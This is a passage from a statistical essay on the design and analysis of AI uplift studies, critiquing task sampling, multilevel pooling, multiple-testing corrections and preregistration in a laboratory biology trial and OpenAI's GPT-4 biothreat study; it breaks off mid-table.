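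Differences between tasks can also be mistaken for differences between people. Suppose a test has an easy task and a hard one, and AI helps only with the hard one, raising everyone's log-odds of completing it by 2. Without AI, novices complete 82% of easy tasks and 8% of hard ones, for an average of 45%. People with a technical background complete 92% and 18%, for an average of 55%. With AI, the averages rise to 60% and 77%. The technical group's average rises more, by 22 points compared with 15, even though AI raised both groups' log-odds by the same amount on each task. The technical group's gain is still larger if we convert the averages to log-odds.

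Gilbert and colleagues found this kind of false interaction in simulations where a treatment's effect on each item was related to how easy the item was. The false interaction disappeared when the model included item-specific treatment effects that could be correlated with easiness. In the real antidepressant data, the correction was small and didn't change any conclusion. But uplift studies often test whether AI helps novices more than skilled people, as RAND did in its cyber trial, and an analysis of total scores can give the wrong answer even with thousands of participants.

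### Pooling the five laboratory tasks

Hong and colleagues used a multilevel model because so few people completed the core tasks in their trial, and they decided on this analysis after the results were in. They fitted four versions, which either included or ignored differences in ability between participants, and either partially pooled the tasks or estimated each one separately. The version they chose included both person ability and partial pooling, like the equation above.

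They chose it by leave-one-out cross-validation, which in effect removes one result at a time, fits the model to the rest and checks how much probability the model assigned to the removed result. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so higher is better. Including person ability raised the pooled model's score from −362.7 to −309.0, a clear improvement. With ability included, partial pooling raised the score only from −310.8 to −309.0. Averaged over 765 results, the pooled model assigned about 66.8% probability to what happened and the unpooled model about 66.6%.

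The paper gives no standard error for that difference. For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann used the same kind of test to decide whether working alone and working with AI require separate abilities, and their preferred model was better by 50.9 points, with a standard error of 10.2. The laboratory data barely distinguish a model in which the five uplifts are related from one in which they are unrelated.

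Cross-validation that leaves out one result at a time also can't test how well a model predicts results on new tasks. When one participant's cloning result is left out, the model is still fitted to the cloning results of 152 other people. A relevant test would leave out all the cloning results and use the other four tasks to predict the uplift on cloning, but five tasks allow only five such tests.

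For completing the core sequence, the chosen model gives a risk ratio of 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35) and a 78% probability that AI helps. The direct comparison of completion rates gave 0.79. The estimate changed direction partly because the model uses results from all five tasks and pulls the poor cloning result towards the other four, on which the AI arm did better. The model also calculates the result for the whole sequence from people's modelled chances of success on each task, so the estimate depends much less on which few people happened to succeed at both cloning and virus production.

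This is a sensible use of the extra data, but it counts some of the evidence twice. Part of the AI arm's lead in virus production comes from its lead in cell culture, which participants had to complete first. As Hong and colleagues describe it, the model has effects for tasks and participants but no term for prerequisites, so it treats the two leads as separate evidence that AI helps.

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary for general readers, says that uplift for the average novice probably lies between 0.69 and 2.4. This range matches the model's interval for the core sequence, but it comes right after the raw completion rates of 5% and 7%, so a reader could easily mistake it for the margin of error on those percentages. That margin is much wider, from 0.24 to 2.62.

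The researchers also fitted a separate model to each task's intermediate steps to estimate how much AI raised the odds of getting further. The probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks. These models assume that AI multiplies the odds of passing every point in the procedure by the same factor. Cloning, where the AI arm led until the last step, doesn't fit that assumption well.

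### Can the trial rule out large effects?

Hong and colleagues used their multilevel model to predict how much AI would help with a reverse-genetics task that wasn't in the trial. The risk ratio was 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and they write that this is "likely ruling out" larger effects. In the discussion the wording becomes stronger, with an upper bound "excluding effects over 2.6X", and the claim is now about average uplift and not about a new task. (The upper limit of 2.62 is the same as in the direct comparison of completion rates, but this is a coincidence.)

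The prediction depends heavily on the spread of uplifts across tasks, and five tasks are too few to estimate it precisely. Even if researchers measured five normally distributed uplifts exactly, the 95% interval for the spread would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. For an estimated spread of 0.5, that is 0.3 to 1.4.

The trial measured its uplifts far from exactly. On the log-odds scale they are about 0.26 for micropipetting, 0.58 for cell culture, −0.20 for cloning, and 0.50 for both virus production and RNA quantification, with standard errors between 0.34 and 0.59. These five numbers differ by less than chance alone would normally produce if AI helped equally with every task, so a common method estimates the spread as zero. But a spread of up to about 0.8 is also compatible with them. (This calculation treats the five results as independent, although the same people produced them.)

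The next table shows how much this matters for an average uplift of 0.35, which is close to the average in the trial. It assumes that the people contribute 0.04 to the variance and that the average comes from five tasks, so that a spread of 0.5 gives the same interval as in the earlier example.

| Spread | Odds ratio on a new task | Risk ratio if 10% succeed without AI | Risk ratio if 50% succeed without AI |
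|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 to 2.1 | 0.96 to 1.9 | 0.98 to 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 to 3.0 | 0.69 to 2.5 | 0.80 to 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 to 4.5 | 0.48 to 3.3 | 0.62 to 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 to 8.3 | 0.26 to 4.8 | 0.39 to 1.8 |

If 10% of people can do the new task without AI, the upper limit stays below 2.6 when the spread is 0.3 but not when it is 0.5. In the antidepressant trials, the spread was about 0.9 times the average effect. The same ratio here would give a spread of about 0.3, so Hong and colleagues' claim would just hold. Nobody knows whether that ratio applies to laboratory work.

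The last column shows a weakness of the risk ratio. If half of all people can do a task without AI, AI can at most double their success rate, so a risk ratio above 2.6 is impossible. In the trial, 55% of the internet arm succeeded at cell culture and 78% at micropipetting, which limits the risk ratios to 1.81 and 1.29. A prediction that mixes easy and hard tasks will therefore have a lower upper limit than one for hard tasks alone, which are mostly what people who worry about attacks care about.

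The prediction also assumes that the new task is exchangeable with the five in the trial, meaning that an expert who hadn't seen any results would have no reason to expect AI to help more or less with the new task than with the others. This is doubtful because participants' transcripts suggest that the models gave usable instructions for routine procedures such as cell culture but often made mistakes with genetic sequences. An expert who knew which kind of work a new task involved could probably make a better guess than the overall average. Hong and colleagues also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they simplified cloning. A model fitted to the tasks they included provides no information about how much AI would help with the work they left out.

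Even if all these assumptions hold, a 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of an effect above its upper limit. A long procedure involves many tasks. If the uplift on each of ten new tasks had a 2.5% chance of exceeding 2.62, the chance that at least one did would be up to about 22%, depending on how closely the uplifts were related.

The claim is reasonable as a rough statement about how much mid-2025 models help, on average, with tasks like these, but it's much weaker as a limit on how far AI could raise success on a single difficult task that nobody has tested.

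### Where the spread comes from when the data are weak

In a Bayesian model with few tasks, the prior for the spread of uplifts across tasks has a large influence. Hong and colleagues describe their priors only as "weakly informative". Their sensitivity analysis compares the four model structures but does not vary this prior. It is also a weak check on the prediction for a new task, because two of the four structures estimate each task separately and so have no distribution from which to draw a new task's uplift. The researchers have published their code, so anyone with access to the data can rerun the model with wider and narrower priors.

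No standard choice of prior would settle the matter. Bürkner and Vehtari (2025), in *Sleep study*, call choosing priors "a highly challenging and complex topic" in practice. The laboratory team used software that Bürkner wrote and a cross-validation method that Vehtari helped develop.

The choice of prior hardly matters when there is plenty of data. Riedl and Weidmann tried six sets of priors on data from 667 people, and the estimated variation in how much people gain from AI stayed between 1.45 and 1.57. The priors mattered more for a weaker result in the same paper, that people appeared to benefit more from AI when their prompts took more account of what it knew. The estimate was about 0.65 under every prior, but the 95% interval excluded zero under only some of them. Variation between tasks is likely to be even more sensitive to the prior when it is estimated from only five tasks.

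Researchers could instead base the prior on earlier experiments. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does this for METR's trial of AI coding tools. It bases the prior on an estimate of how much effects usually vary between studies, drawn from 276 collections of medical trials and six collections of studies from economics and psychology. This is more transparent than choosing a number by intuition, but variation between medical trials may be a poor guide to variation between laboratory tasks. Trials with results for each item would be a closer match. When Gilbert and colleagues analysed 24 antidepressant trials separately, the estimated spread averaged 0.13 and was between 0.08 and 0.19 for the middle half of the trials. Researchers could build a similar collection from uplift studies if more of them published results for each person and task.

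### An advantage that depended on 20 questions

Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed an experiment that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, to see whether its conclusions would hold with different questions. In the experiment, 1,621 people judged whether book or beer reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. There were 50 book reviews, 50 beer reviews and 20 LSAT questions. Some people worked alone, while others saw an AI system's answer with its confidence and, in some conditions, an explanation. The AI was a classifier with fixed answers, not a chatbot.

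The original study found that people with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone on all three tests. Beating both is a stricter standard than uplift over people alone. On the LSAT questions, people scored 58% alone and 69% with AI, and the AI scored 65% by itself. The uplift was 11 points, but the advantage over the AI was only about four.

Riedl and Weidmann then treated the questions as a sample of those the researchers could have used. The table shows the resulting advantage of people working with the AI over people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

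| Test | Questions | Advantage in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 50 | 3.6 | 1.0 to 6.6 |
| Beer reviews | 50 | 4.8 | 1.0 to 7.2 |
| LSAT | 20 | 4.2 | −2.1 to 9.9 |

They conclude that the advantage generalises to other reviews but not to other LSAT questions. However, twenty questions are too few to tell whether the advantage would disappear on a new set of LSAT questions. The estimate of 4.2 points lies between the other two, and the interval includes advantages of almost 10 points.

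The interval may even be too narrow. The AI answered 13 of the 20 LSAT questions correctly. The analysis allowed for other possible questions but still fixed the AI's score at 65%, although it might get 11 or 15 right on a new set of 20.

The share matters because AI's effect depended strongly on whether its answer was correct. People with AI scored about 25 points higher than people alone on LSAT questions that the AI got right, and 14 points lower on those it got wrong. On all 23 questions that the AI got wrong across the three tests, people did worse with it than without it. If these effects stayed the same on a new test, an AI that was right 85% of the time would raise people's scores by about 19 points. An AI that was right 40% of the time would raise them by about one point, and one that was right less than roughly 37% of the time would lower them. Researchers can check the AI's accuracy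 on new questions without recruiting anyone, which makes that accuracy a much better basis for predicting uplift than the average uplift on 20 old questions.

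## Analyses chosen after the data are in, and what preregistration prevents

Hong and colleagues chose the pooled model of the five laboratory tasks after seeing how few people had completed the core sequence, so it is an exploratory analysis, and they openly label it as one. The choice was sensible, but p-values and intervals rest on the assumption that the researchers would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like, which is false if the results influenced the choice.

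### How choices multiply

When AI has no effect, a test at the 5% level still gives a significant result 5% of the time. A study that runs ten independent tests then has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of at least one significant result.

Researchers can easily analyse an uplift study in more than ten ways. They can compare completion or partial progress, include everyone or only those who attended regularly, analyse all participants or only the novices, use a one-sided or a two-sided test, and keep or drop a task that looks faulty. With two options for each of these five choices, there are 32 possible analyses. Because these analyses use the same people and mostly the same results, the chance of at least one false positive is lower than it would be with 32 separate experiments, but it is still well above 5%. For ten two-sided tests whose results correlate at 0.5, it is about 29%.

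Researchers can have this problem without running all these tests or hunting for a good result. Gelman and Loken argue in *The garden of forking paths* (2013) that the problem arises if researchers would have analysed different data differently. Suppose a team notices that the AI arm did much better on one of five tasks, thinks of a good reason why AI should help there, and tests only that task. With other data, the team would have picked another task and probably found a good reason for that one too. If AI has no effect on any of the five tasks and the tasks are independent, a one-sided test of the task with the strongest lead will be significant in about 23% of studies.

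The same freedom can hide an effect. A team that hopes for a reassuring answer can choose a very demanding outcome, a small subgroup or a severe correction for multiple tests, then report no significant effect. Academic researchers usually gain more from finding an effect than from finding none, but a developer that wants to release a model may have the opposite incentive.

Good evidence shows that reasonable analysts disagree about the same data. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts independently reanalyse the original data. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a set tolerance. The conclusions were more stable, with 74% of reanalyses agreeing with the original study, 24% finding no effect or being inconclusive,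 and 2% finding the opposite effect. These studies were not about AI uplift, but the results suggest that the choice of analyst affects the estimated size of an effect more than its direction. This matters for safety research, where the question is often whether an uplift is large enough to worry about.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

In an early uplift study, the main conclusion depended largely on a correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biology experts, who had PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and its model GPT-4. Everyone attempted five written tasks and did no laboratory work. Each task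 covered one stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation or release.

Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which answers came from people with GPT-4. OpenAI also measured how long people took and asked how difficult they found each task. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Average completeness was 0.82 points higher among experts and 0.41 points higher among students. OpenAI found no clear effect on innovation, time taken or perceived difficulty.

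OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test for each combination of measure, task and group, for a total of 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 tests. It applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. After the correction, no difference was significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 "provides at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. In a footnote, it added that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure and made no correction.

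The correction made real effects harder to detect, especially because each test compared only 25 people with 25 others. Suppose GPT-4 raised scores on a task by half a standard deviation. A single one-sided test at the 5% level would have had about 54% power to detect this. If the correction covered all 50 tests, it would have lowered the threshold to 0.1% and the power to about 8%.

### Marcus's objection

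The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test and so understated the risk. In his view, a Bonferroni correction is meant for studies in which researchers try many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis, but OpenAI had one obvious question, whether access to GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and could have answered it with a single uncorrected test of total accuracy.

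Marcus is right about the design. If GPT-4 helped by half a standard deviation on all five tasks, and a person's scores on any two tasks correlated at 0.5, a single test on people's average scores would have about 73% power, far more than 8%. The power is higher because averaging removes some of the noise and there is only one test. The result would apply only to those five tasks, but the same is true of the 50 separate tests.

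The uncorrected result is harder to interpret. OpenAI mentions no preregistered plan that made total accuracy the main outcome. With five measures and two groups, there were ten overall comparisons that someone could have called the obvious one afterwards. Accuracy is the most natural choice, since OpenAI put it first and used it to define a worrying score, but it was still chosen as the single test after the results were in. The footnote also doesn't specify which group it refers to. OpenAI released its raw data, so readers can check whether the result for either group would remain statistically significant after a correction for two tests or for ten.

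Marcus also points out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compares this to five coin flips all coming up tails, a chance of 1 in 32. But coin flips are independent, and the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If chance put slightly better researchers in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to lead on every task. If the differences on any two tasks correlate at 0.5, the chance that all five favour GPT-4 when it has no effect is 1 in 6.

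Marcus also says that experts were four times more likely to succeed at formulation with GPT-4. Four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it. The comparison has the same weakness as the fishing expeditions, because it covers only one task out of five in one group out of two. A one-sided Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.17 even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

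The results also don't show that experts benefit more than students. OpenAI gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations with the model included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. The experts may have gained more because of their knowledge, the more compliant model or chance.

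Marcus's best point is that a non-significant result doesn't prove there is no effect. "At most a mild uplift" is a claim about an upper limit, so it needs a confidence interval. If experts' average scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% interval around their gain of 0.88 points would run from about 0 to 1.7. OpenAI said it didn't know how large a gain would be dangerous, which makes it hard to call the upper end mild.

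Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that OpenAI's results would have been significant without the correction. That claim is broader than OpenAI's footnote, which covered only total accuracy. Marcus and OpenAI disagreed less than the dispute suggests, since OpenAI had already written that standard statistical methods guard mainly against false positives, while a false negative may be much worse when the question is whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI still used a strict correction, and its headline result followed from that choice.

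A plan written beforehand could have prevented most of this. It might have specified one test of total accuracy in each group at the 2.5% level, followed by tests of single tasks only in a group where that first test was significant. Marcus called for a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test, which is a better remedy than arguing over the old data.

The strictness of the significance threshold is a separate choice. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, recommend requiring p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because early false positives could set bad precedents. This threshold suits a test of a company's claim that its product makes workers more productive, but it suits a safety test less well because it makes real effects easier to miss. A study with about 290 people per arm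 has 80% power to distinguish success rates of 20% and 30% at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. At p < 0.005, its power falls to about 50%, so it would miss a dangerous improvement of that size about half the time. Restoring 80% power would take nearly 500 people per arm.

### What the laboratory trial registered and changed

Preregistration makes choices like these visible because researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses, outcomes and analyses before they see the data. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues has one of the fullest records of any uplift study, and it shows that even this careful team changed its plans.

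| When | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Before participants started | Registered the trial, with completion of the three core tasks as the main outcome and a one-sided z-test |
| Day 2 | Added an easier standard for micropipetting, because few people were passing and nobody could move on without it |
| Before anyone submitted a cloning sample | Lowered the yield required for the cloning milestone |
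| After the trial started, before unblinding | Registered a full analysis plan, which replaced the z-test with Fisher's exact test |
| After the trial ended, before unblinding | Lowered the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of the original |
| After seeing the results | Chose the pooled model |

Unblinding is when the analysts learn who was in which arm. Before it, they could see that few people were succeeding, but not whether changing a rule would help the AI arm or the internet arm. This makes the lower threshold for virus production less worrying. It affected the main outcome, which included that task, but the researchers couldn't have chosen it to favor either arm. They explain that the supplied materials made the original threshold unrealistic, and they set the new one to match what their own staff achieved. Reporting the results at both thresholds would show whether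 the change mattered.

The switch from a z-test to Fisher's exact test also had a good reason, because Fisher's test avoids the z-test's approximation, which works badly when there are few successes. The choice made no practical difference for the main outcome. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.76, and the z-test gives 0.64 when applied to the published counts.

The one-sided tests were part of the original registration. In the direction that favours AI, a one-sided test at 5% has the same threshold as a two-sided test at 10%, so it is more likely to raise a false alarm and less likely to miss a danger than a two-sided test at 5%. That trade is reasonable in a safety study if the researchers make it beforehand. Choosing the side after seeing which arm did better would double the rate of false positives.

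The decision not to correct for multiple tests is more debatable. Hong and colleagues had four secondary outcomes, success on each task other than micropipetting, and argue that no correction was needed because each reflects a distinct skill. That is reasonable for a reader who only wants to know about cloning. But a claim that AI helped with at least one task would need a correction, since four independent tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck.

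In their subgroup analyses, Hong and colleagues avoid the common mistake of treating a result that is significant in one arm but not the other as evidence that the arms differ. People with higher scores for non-verbal reasoning were significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture in the internet arm (odds ratio 1.95, p = 0.020) but not in the AI arm (odds ratio 1.84, p = 0.075). The odds ratios were almost the same, and a direct test of whether they differed gave a p-value of 0.90, so these results aren't evidence that AI makes reasoning ability matter less. Hong and colleagues rightly conclude that they found no subgroup with a substantially different effect. Participants took the reasoning test only at the end of the study, so it wasn't a true baseline.

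### Seven answers about cell culture

Cell culture was the task that showed the strongest sign of a benefit. In the main analysis, which included everyone, 69% of the AI arm and 55% of the internet arm succeeded (p = 0.059, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, or finished every task early, the rates were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025, below the threshold).

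Most of the change comes from smaller denominators. Leaving out the others removed 13 people from the AI arm and 12 from the internet arm, nearly all of whom had counted as failures. This raised both success rates by about the same factor, so the risk ratio hardly moved (from 1.25 to 1.28), but the gap between them widened from 14 to 17 percentage points.

Random assignment doesn't fully protect the second comparison from bias, because AI access could have affected who kept attending. For example, if it encouraged struggling novices to stay, the full attenders in the AI arm would include more weak participants. The similar numbers of exclusions make a large distortion unlikely but can't rule one out. The researchers planned this analysis in advance as a supporting one, and an independent committee decided who qualified without knowing which arm they were in. The analysis is good supporting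 evidence, but it can't replace the main one.

The next table lists these two results with others for the same task. All the p-values are one-sided except the last. The 0.042 comes from applying the z-test, without a continuity correction, to the published counts.

| What the analysis compares | Who is included | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Success, with Fisher's exact test | Everyone | 0.059 |
| Success, with the z-test from the first registration | Everyone | 0.042 |
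| Success, with Fisher's exact test | Full attenders | 0.025 |
| Reaching the intermediate milestone | Everyone | 0.099 |
| Reaching the intermediate milestone | Full attenders | 0.062 |
| How soon people succeeded (log-rank test) | Everyone | 0.012 |
| Average time to success within the trial | Everyone | 0.02 |

A researcher who wanted a significant result could have reported any of the four smallest of these p-values and defended the choice, and one who wanted a null result could have chosen from three others. Hong and colleagues' original test would have given a significant main result for cell culture, so they almost certainly didn't change the test to make AI look more helpful.

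The seven analyses use the same people and much the same outcomes, so they don't count as seven separate pieces of evidence. Their results are fairly consistent, though, and together they indicate that AI probably helped with cell culture and that people with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average. The evidence is moderate, and even the p-value of 0.025 would fail a Bonferroni correction for the four secondary outcomes, which requires 0.0125. Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that AI access "did improve cell culture performance", which is more certain than their main analysis supports.

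### Twenty-one steps out of twenty-two

The trial's most striking exploratory result is that the AI arm led on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Active Site's count of 16 out of 17 appears to leave out RNA quantification, since the three core tasks have 17 steps in total.

If AI had no effect, the chance that at least 21 of the 22 steps would favour it depends heavily on how strongly the steps are correlated. If they were independent, the chance would be about 1 in 180,000, but they are far from independent. If the differences between the arms on any two steps correlated at 0.5, every count from 0 to 22 would be equally likely, and the chance would be 2 in 23, or about 9%. Neither figure is exact, because steps within a single task probably correlate more strongly than 0.5, and steps in different tasks less strongly.

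The count also depends on how the steps are defined. The researchers had registered a milestone for each task, and the AI arm was slightly behind on the one for virus production (13.0% against 13.2%). The later list of steps replaced this milestone with a similar measure that had a cut-off one fifth as high, and the AI arm was ahead on that. With the registered milestone, the count would have been 20 out of 22. The first step of every task also relied on participants' own reports that they had started, and participants knew which arm they were in.

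The researchers may have had good reasons for the lower cut-off. They explain that the registered milestones came late in each procedure and so couldn't distinguish people who had made a good start from those who had barely begun. The finer steps are more informative about this, and the general pattern suggests that AI helped people get started, but the count can't serve as a significance test.

### No uplift or modest uplift

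Accurate numbers from this trial can support either description. Someone could report no uplift by citing the registered outcome, on which the AI arm did slightly worse, and the secondary outcomes, none of which was significant when everyone was included. They could also report a modest uplift by citing the pooled model's estimate of about 1.4 for a typical task, the quicker success at cell culture and the 21 steps.

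Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that the models did little to raise the number of novices who finished complex procedures, but also credit them with a "modest performance benefit". Active Site similarly reports no significant advantage on its most demanding measure, followed by signs of a "positive trend". Both summaries are fair to the data, but a reader who remembers only half of either one will be misled.

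The registered and exploratory results concern different outcomes, since AI could help people with the early parts of several tasks without helping more of them finish all three core tasks in eight weeks. The researchers committed to the registered comparison before they saw any results, and chose the pooled model and the list of steps later. The registered comparison found no uplift, but with so few successes it had little power and couldn't rule out a substantial relative benefit. The exploratory analyses suggest a modest benefit that another trial should test, so "no uplift" is the wrong summary of the results.

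### What a registered plan leaves open

Registering a plan doesn't improve it. Five tasks that represent an attack badly will still do so even if the researchers name them a year in advance. Registration also doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having only five tasks, because that uncertainty comes from the tasks the study left out.

A study can also follow its registered plan exactly and still have low power, which makes significant results misleading as well as rare. Given the numbers in the laboratory trial, the difference in cell culture had to reach about 13 percentage points to be significant in a one-sided z-test. If the true benefit were 5 points, any significant result in AI's favour would overstate it by a factor of at least 2.6.

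Many plans are also too vague to rule out many after-the-fact choices. "We will test whether AI access improves performance on biology tasks" leaves open which tasks count, how to combine them, whom to exclude and which test to use. A more useful plan might specify the difference between arms in the average number of steps completed across five named tasks, weighted equally. It would include everyone assigned to an arm and count the steps dropouts completed before leaving. An outsider given that plan and the data should get the same number as the researchers.

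Even a precise plan helps only if someone compares it with the published paper. Kelly and colleagues write that preregistration improves credibility only when researchers adhere to it, and ask researchers to document and justify every deviation. They go further than most in asking for an independent party to check that a registration is complete and that the analysis code produces the published numbers. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following their proposed guidelines improves research.

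Registered reports can catch poor tasks and low statistical power, because a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data, when they can still change the tasks. The journal also agrees in advance to publish the results whatever they are. However, this delays the study, which is a serious drawback when several new models may come out before the review ends.

### Making the remaining choices visible

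The most useful addition to an ordinary preregistration is a complete list of tasks, with each task's weight in the main estimate and the rules for excluding a task. Zhang and colleagues had to deal with questions that participants found online and with an exercise whose instructions were incomplete. Researchers could commit beforehand to dropping any task whose answers leak, whichever arm benefits, and to reporting the overall result with and without it. Similar rules should cover people who stop attending, people in the internet arm who use AI anyway, and tasks on which almost nobody succeeds.

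Blinded analysis lets analysts handle problems their plan didn't foresee without seeing how their choices affect the result. They first work on a copy of the data in which the arm labels have been randomly shuffled. They can see how many people succeeded, which values look wrong and whether a statistical model fits, but any difference between the arms is due to chance. Once they have fixed the exclusions and the code, they run the code on the real labels. Replacing "AI" and "internet" with "A" and "B" is a weaker safeguard, because the analysts can still see that one arm did better and may guess which it is. Hong and colleagues wrote their main analysis code before unblinding, so their change of test deserves more trust than the same change made after unblinding.

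When several analyses are defensible, researchers can publish them all side by side, as in the cell-culture table for one task, to show whether a conclusion depends on a single choice. This works only if they choose the analyses honestly, since a team could hide an inconvenient result among 30 insensitive ones. Counting the significant results doesn't help, for the same reason that counting steps doesn't. The analysts should explain which analysis best fits the question and how much the estimate changes under the others. Aczel and colleagues likewise recommend that researchers explore and report this kind of uncertainty.

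Readers could do much of this themselves if researchers released a table with one row for each person and task, giving the arm, the score and the time taken. They could then change the weights, leave out a task or fit a different multilevel model. OpenAI withheld its tasks and grading criteria because they might help an attacker, and the same concern applies to other safety studies. But the table wouldn't have to include the tasks themselves. Labels such as "task 3, planning, no manual work" would be enough for most reanalyses, and researchers could remove details that might identify participants.

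These safeguards are no reason to avoid exploratory work. In the laboratory trial, only nine people completed the registered outcome, so a team that looked no further would have learned very little from eight weeks of work by 153 people. The exploratory analyses suggested that AI helped people get started, and the transcripts pointed to incorrect genetic sequences as a likely obstacle in cloning. In a safety study, researchers may also notice an unexpected sign of danger. The danger is no less likely to be real because the comparison wasn't registered, and ignoring it may be much worse than doing a quick follow-up.

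Hong and colleagues call their pooled model "post-hoc" in the abstract, where most readers will see it. Readers need that label to judge how many analyses researchers may have tried before reporting a result. Another trial could now register the number of completed steps as its main outcome, define each step in advance and recruit new participants. The same analysis would then be a real test of whether AI helps novices complete more steps.

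## How to choose tasks and divide them among participants

Researchers need to decide which tasks to run, and who attempts which, before they recruit anyone, because neither registration nor later analysis can fully make up for badly chosen tasks.

### From a question to a list of tasks

The researchers first define the task population precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether a given task belongs to it. For example, "everything a novice would have to do to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence" is usable, while "biology tasks" is too vague. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not cover all of the tasks in the first definition, because no participant had to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

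Next, the researchers use stratified sampling. They list the kinds of task in the population, such as finding information, planning, data analysis, routine bench work and troubleshooting, and draw a few tasks at random from each kind. In the invented study from earlier, uplift had a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks, so ten tasks drawn at random would contribute 15²/10 = 22.5 to the variance. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of task, and half of the variance in uplift is between kinds. Two tasks from each kind would then contribute only 11.25, the same as 20 tasks drawn without regard to kind. Two per kind is the practical minimum, because researchers can't estimate how much uplift varies within a kind from a single task. If one kind makes up 10% of the population but 30% of the tested tasks, it should get a weight of 10% in the average.

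Nobody has a complete list of what attackers do. As a workable substitute, several experts can each write more candidate tasks than the study needs, and the researchers can then choose among them at random. This still misses tasks that no expert thought of, but it prevents the researchers from selecting the tasks they prefer.

A pilot then checks how hard the tasks are, and even a small one can reveal that the expected success rate is far off. Hong and colleagues expected 58.5% of the internet arm to complete molecular cloning, but 18% did. A pilot with 20 people would have produced three or four successes instead of the expected 12. But a pilot of an eight-week task takes eight weeks. One practitioner suggested to Paskov and colleagues that AI agents could take part in pilots. Agents can find broken instructions and loopholes cheaply, but their success rates are a poor guide to how hard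 novices will find a task.

Piloting tasks for difficulty is safest without AI access, because researchers then can't select tasks by how much AI helps. If every novice fails a task in the pilot, researchers should hesitate to drop it, since AI might make that task possible for novices. Scoring partial progress usually avoids the floor effect and keeps the task in the study.

Finally, the researchers commit to the list, the weights and an ordered set of reserve tasks. If a task turns out to be faulty, the next reserve replaces it. A team that can't publish dangerous tasks can publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the list later.

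### Why convenient tasks bias the average

Suppose half of a task population is desk work, where AI raises scores by 20 points, and half is hands-on work, where it raises them by 5. The average uplift is 12.5 points. A team that tests eight desk tasks and two hands-on tasks, because desk tasks are cheaper, will get an average of about 17. Testing more tasks in the same proportions would narrow the confidence interval but leave it centered near 17. Weighting each type of task by its share of the population can correct the error, but only if the team tested some hands-on tasks.

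Picking tasks because models do well on them causes a similar bias. Suppose uplift has a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks and correlates at 0.5 with the model's score when working alone. If the team keeps the quarter of candidate tasks with the highest model scores, those scores will average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so uplift on the chosen tasks will exceed the population average by about 0.5 × 1.27 × 15 ≈ 9.5 points. If the population average is 10 points, the study will estimate about 19.5.

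An early trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), used a single task, writing an HTTP server in JavaScript. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report that the trial found a 56% speed-up, but object that the task is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the models' training data.

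Task selection can also make AI look less helpful. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that Humanity's Last Exam, one of the benchmarks Zhang and colleagues used, included only questions that leading models failed. Results on those questions may understate how much the same models help with ordinary questions.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes a hypothetical coding benchmark with very stable scores. The benchmark's questions came from a popular tutorial site, and the highest-scoring models were the ones trained on that site. Adding more questions from the site would give a more precise estimate of how well models answer tutorial questions, but no better evidence of their general coding skill.

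### Giving each person only some of the tasks

A study can include many tasks and give each participant only a small subset of them, as long as the subsets together cover the whole list. This design is called matrix sampling, and large surveys of school achievement also use it.

In the invented study, 150 people each attempted the same five tasks, for 750 attempts in total. The researchers could get the same number of attempts with 25 tasks by dividing them into five sets of five and giving each set to 30 people, 15 in each arm. People's average scores over five tasks had a standard deviation of 25 points. Suppose that lasting differences between people have a standard deviation of 20 points and that the rest of the variation is luck on individual attempts. The table compares these two designs with a third that has 75 tasks.

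| Tasks | Tasks per person | Attempts per task | Standard error of the average uplift | 95% interval | Standard error of one task's uplift |
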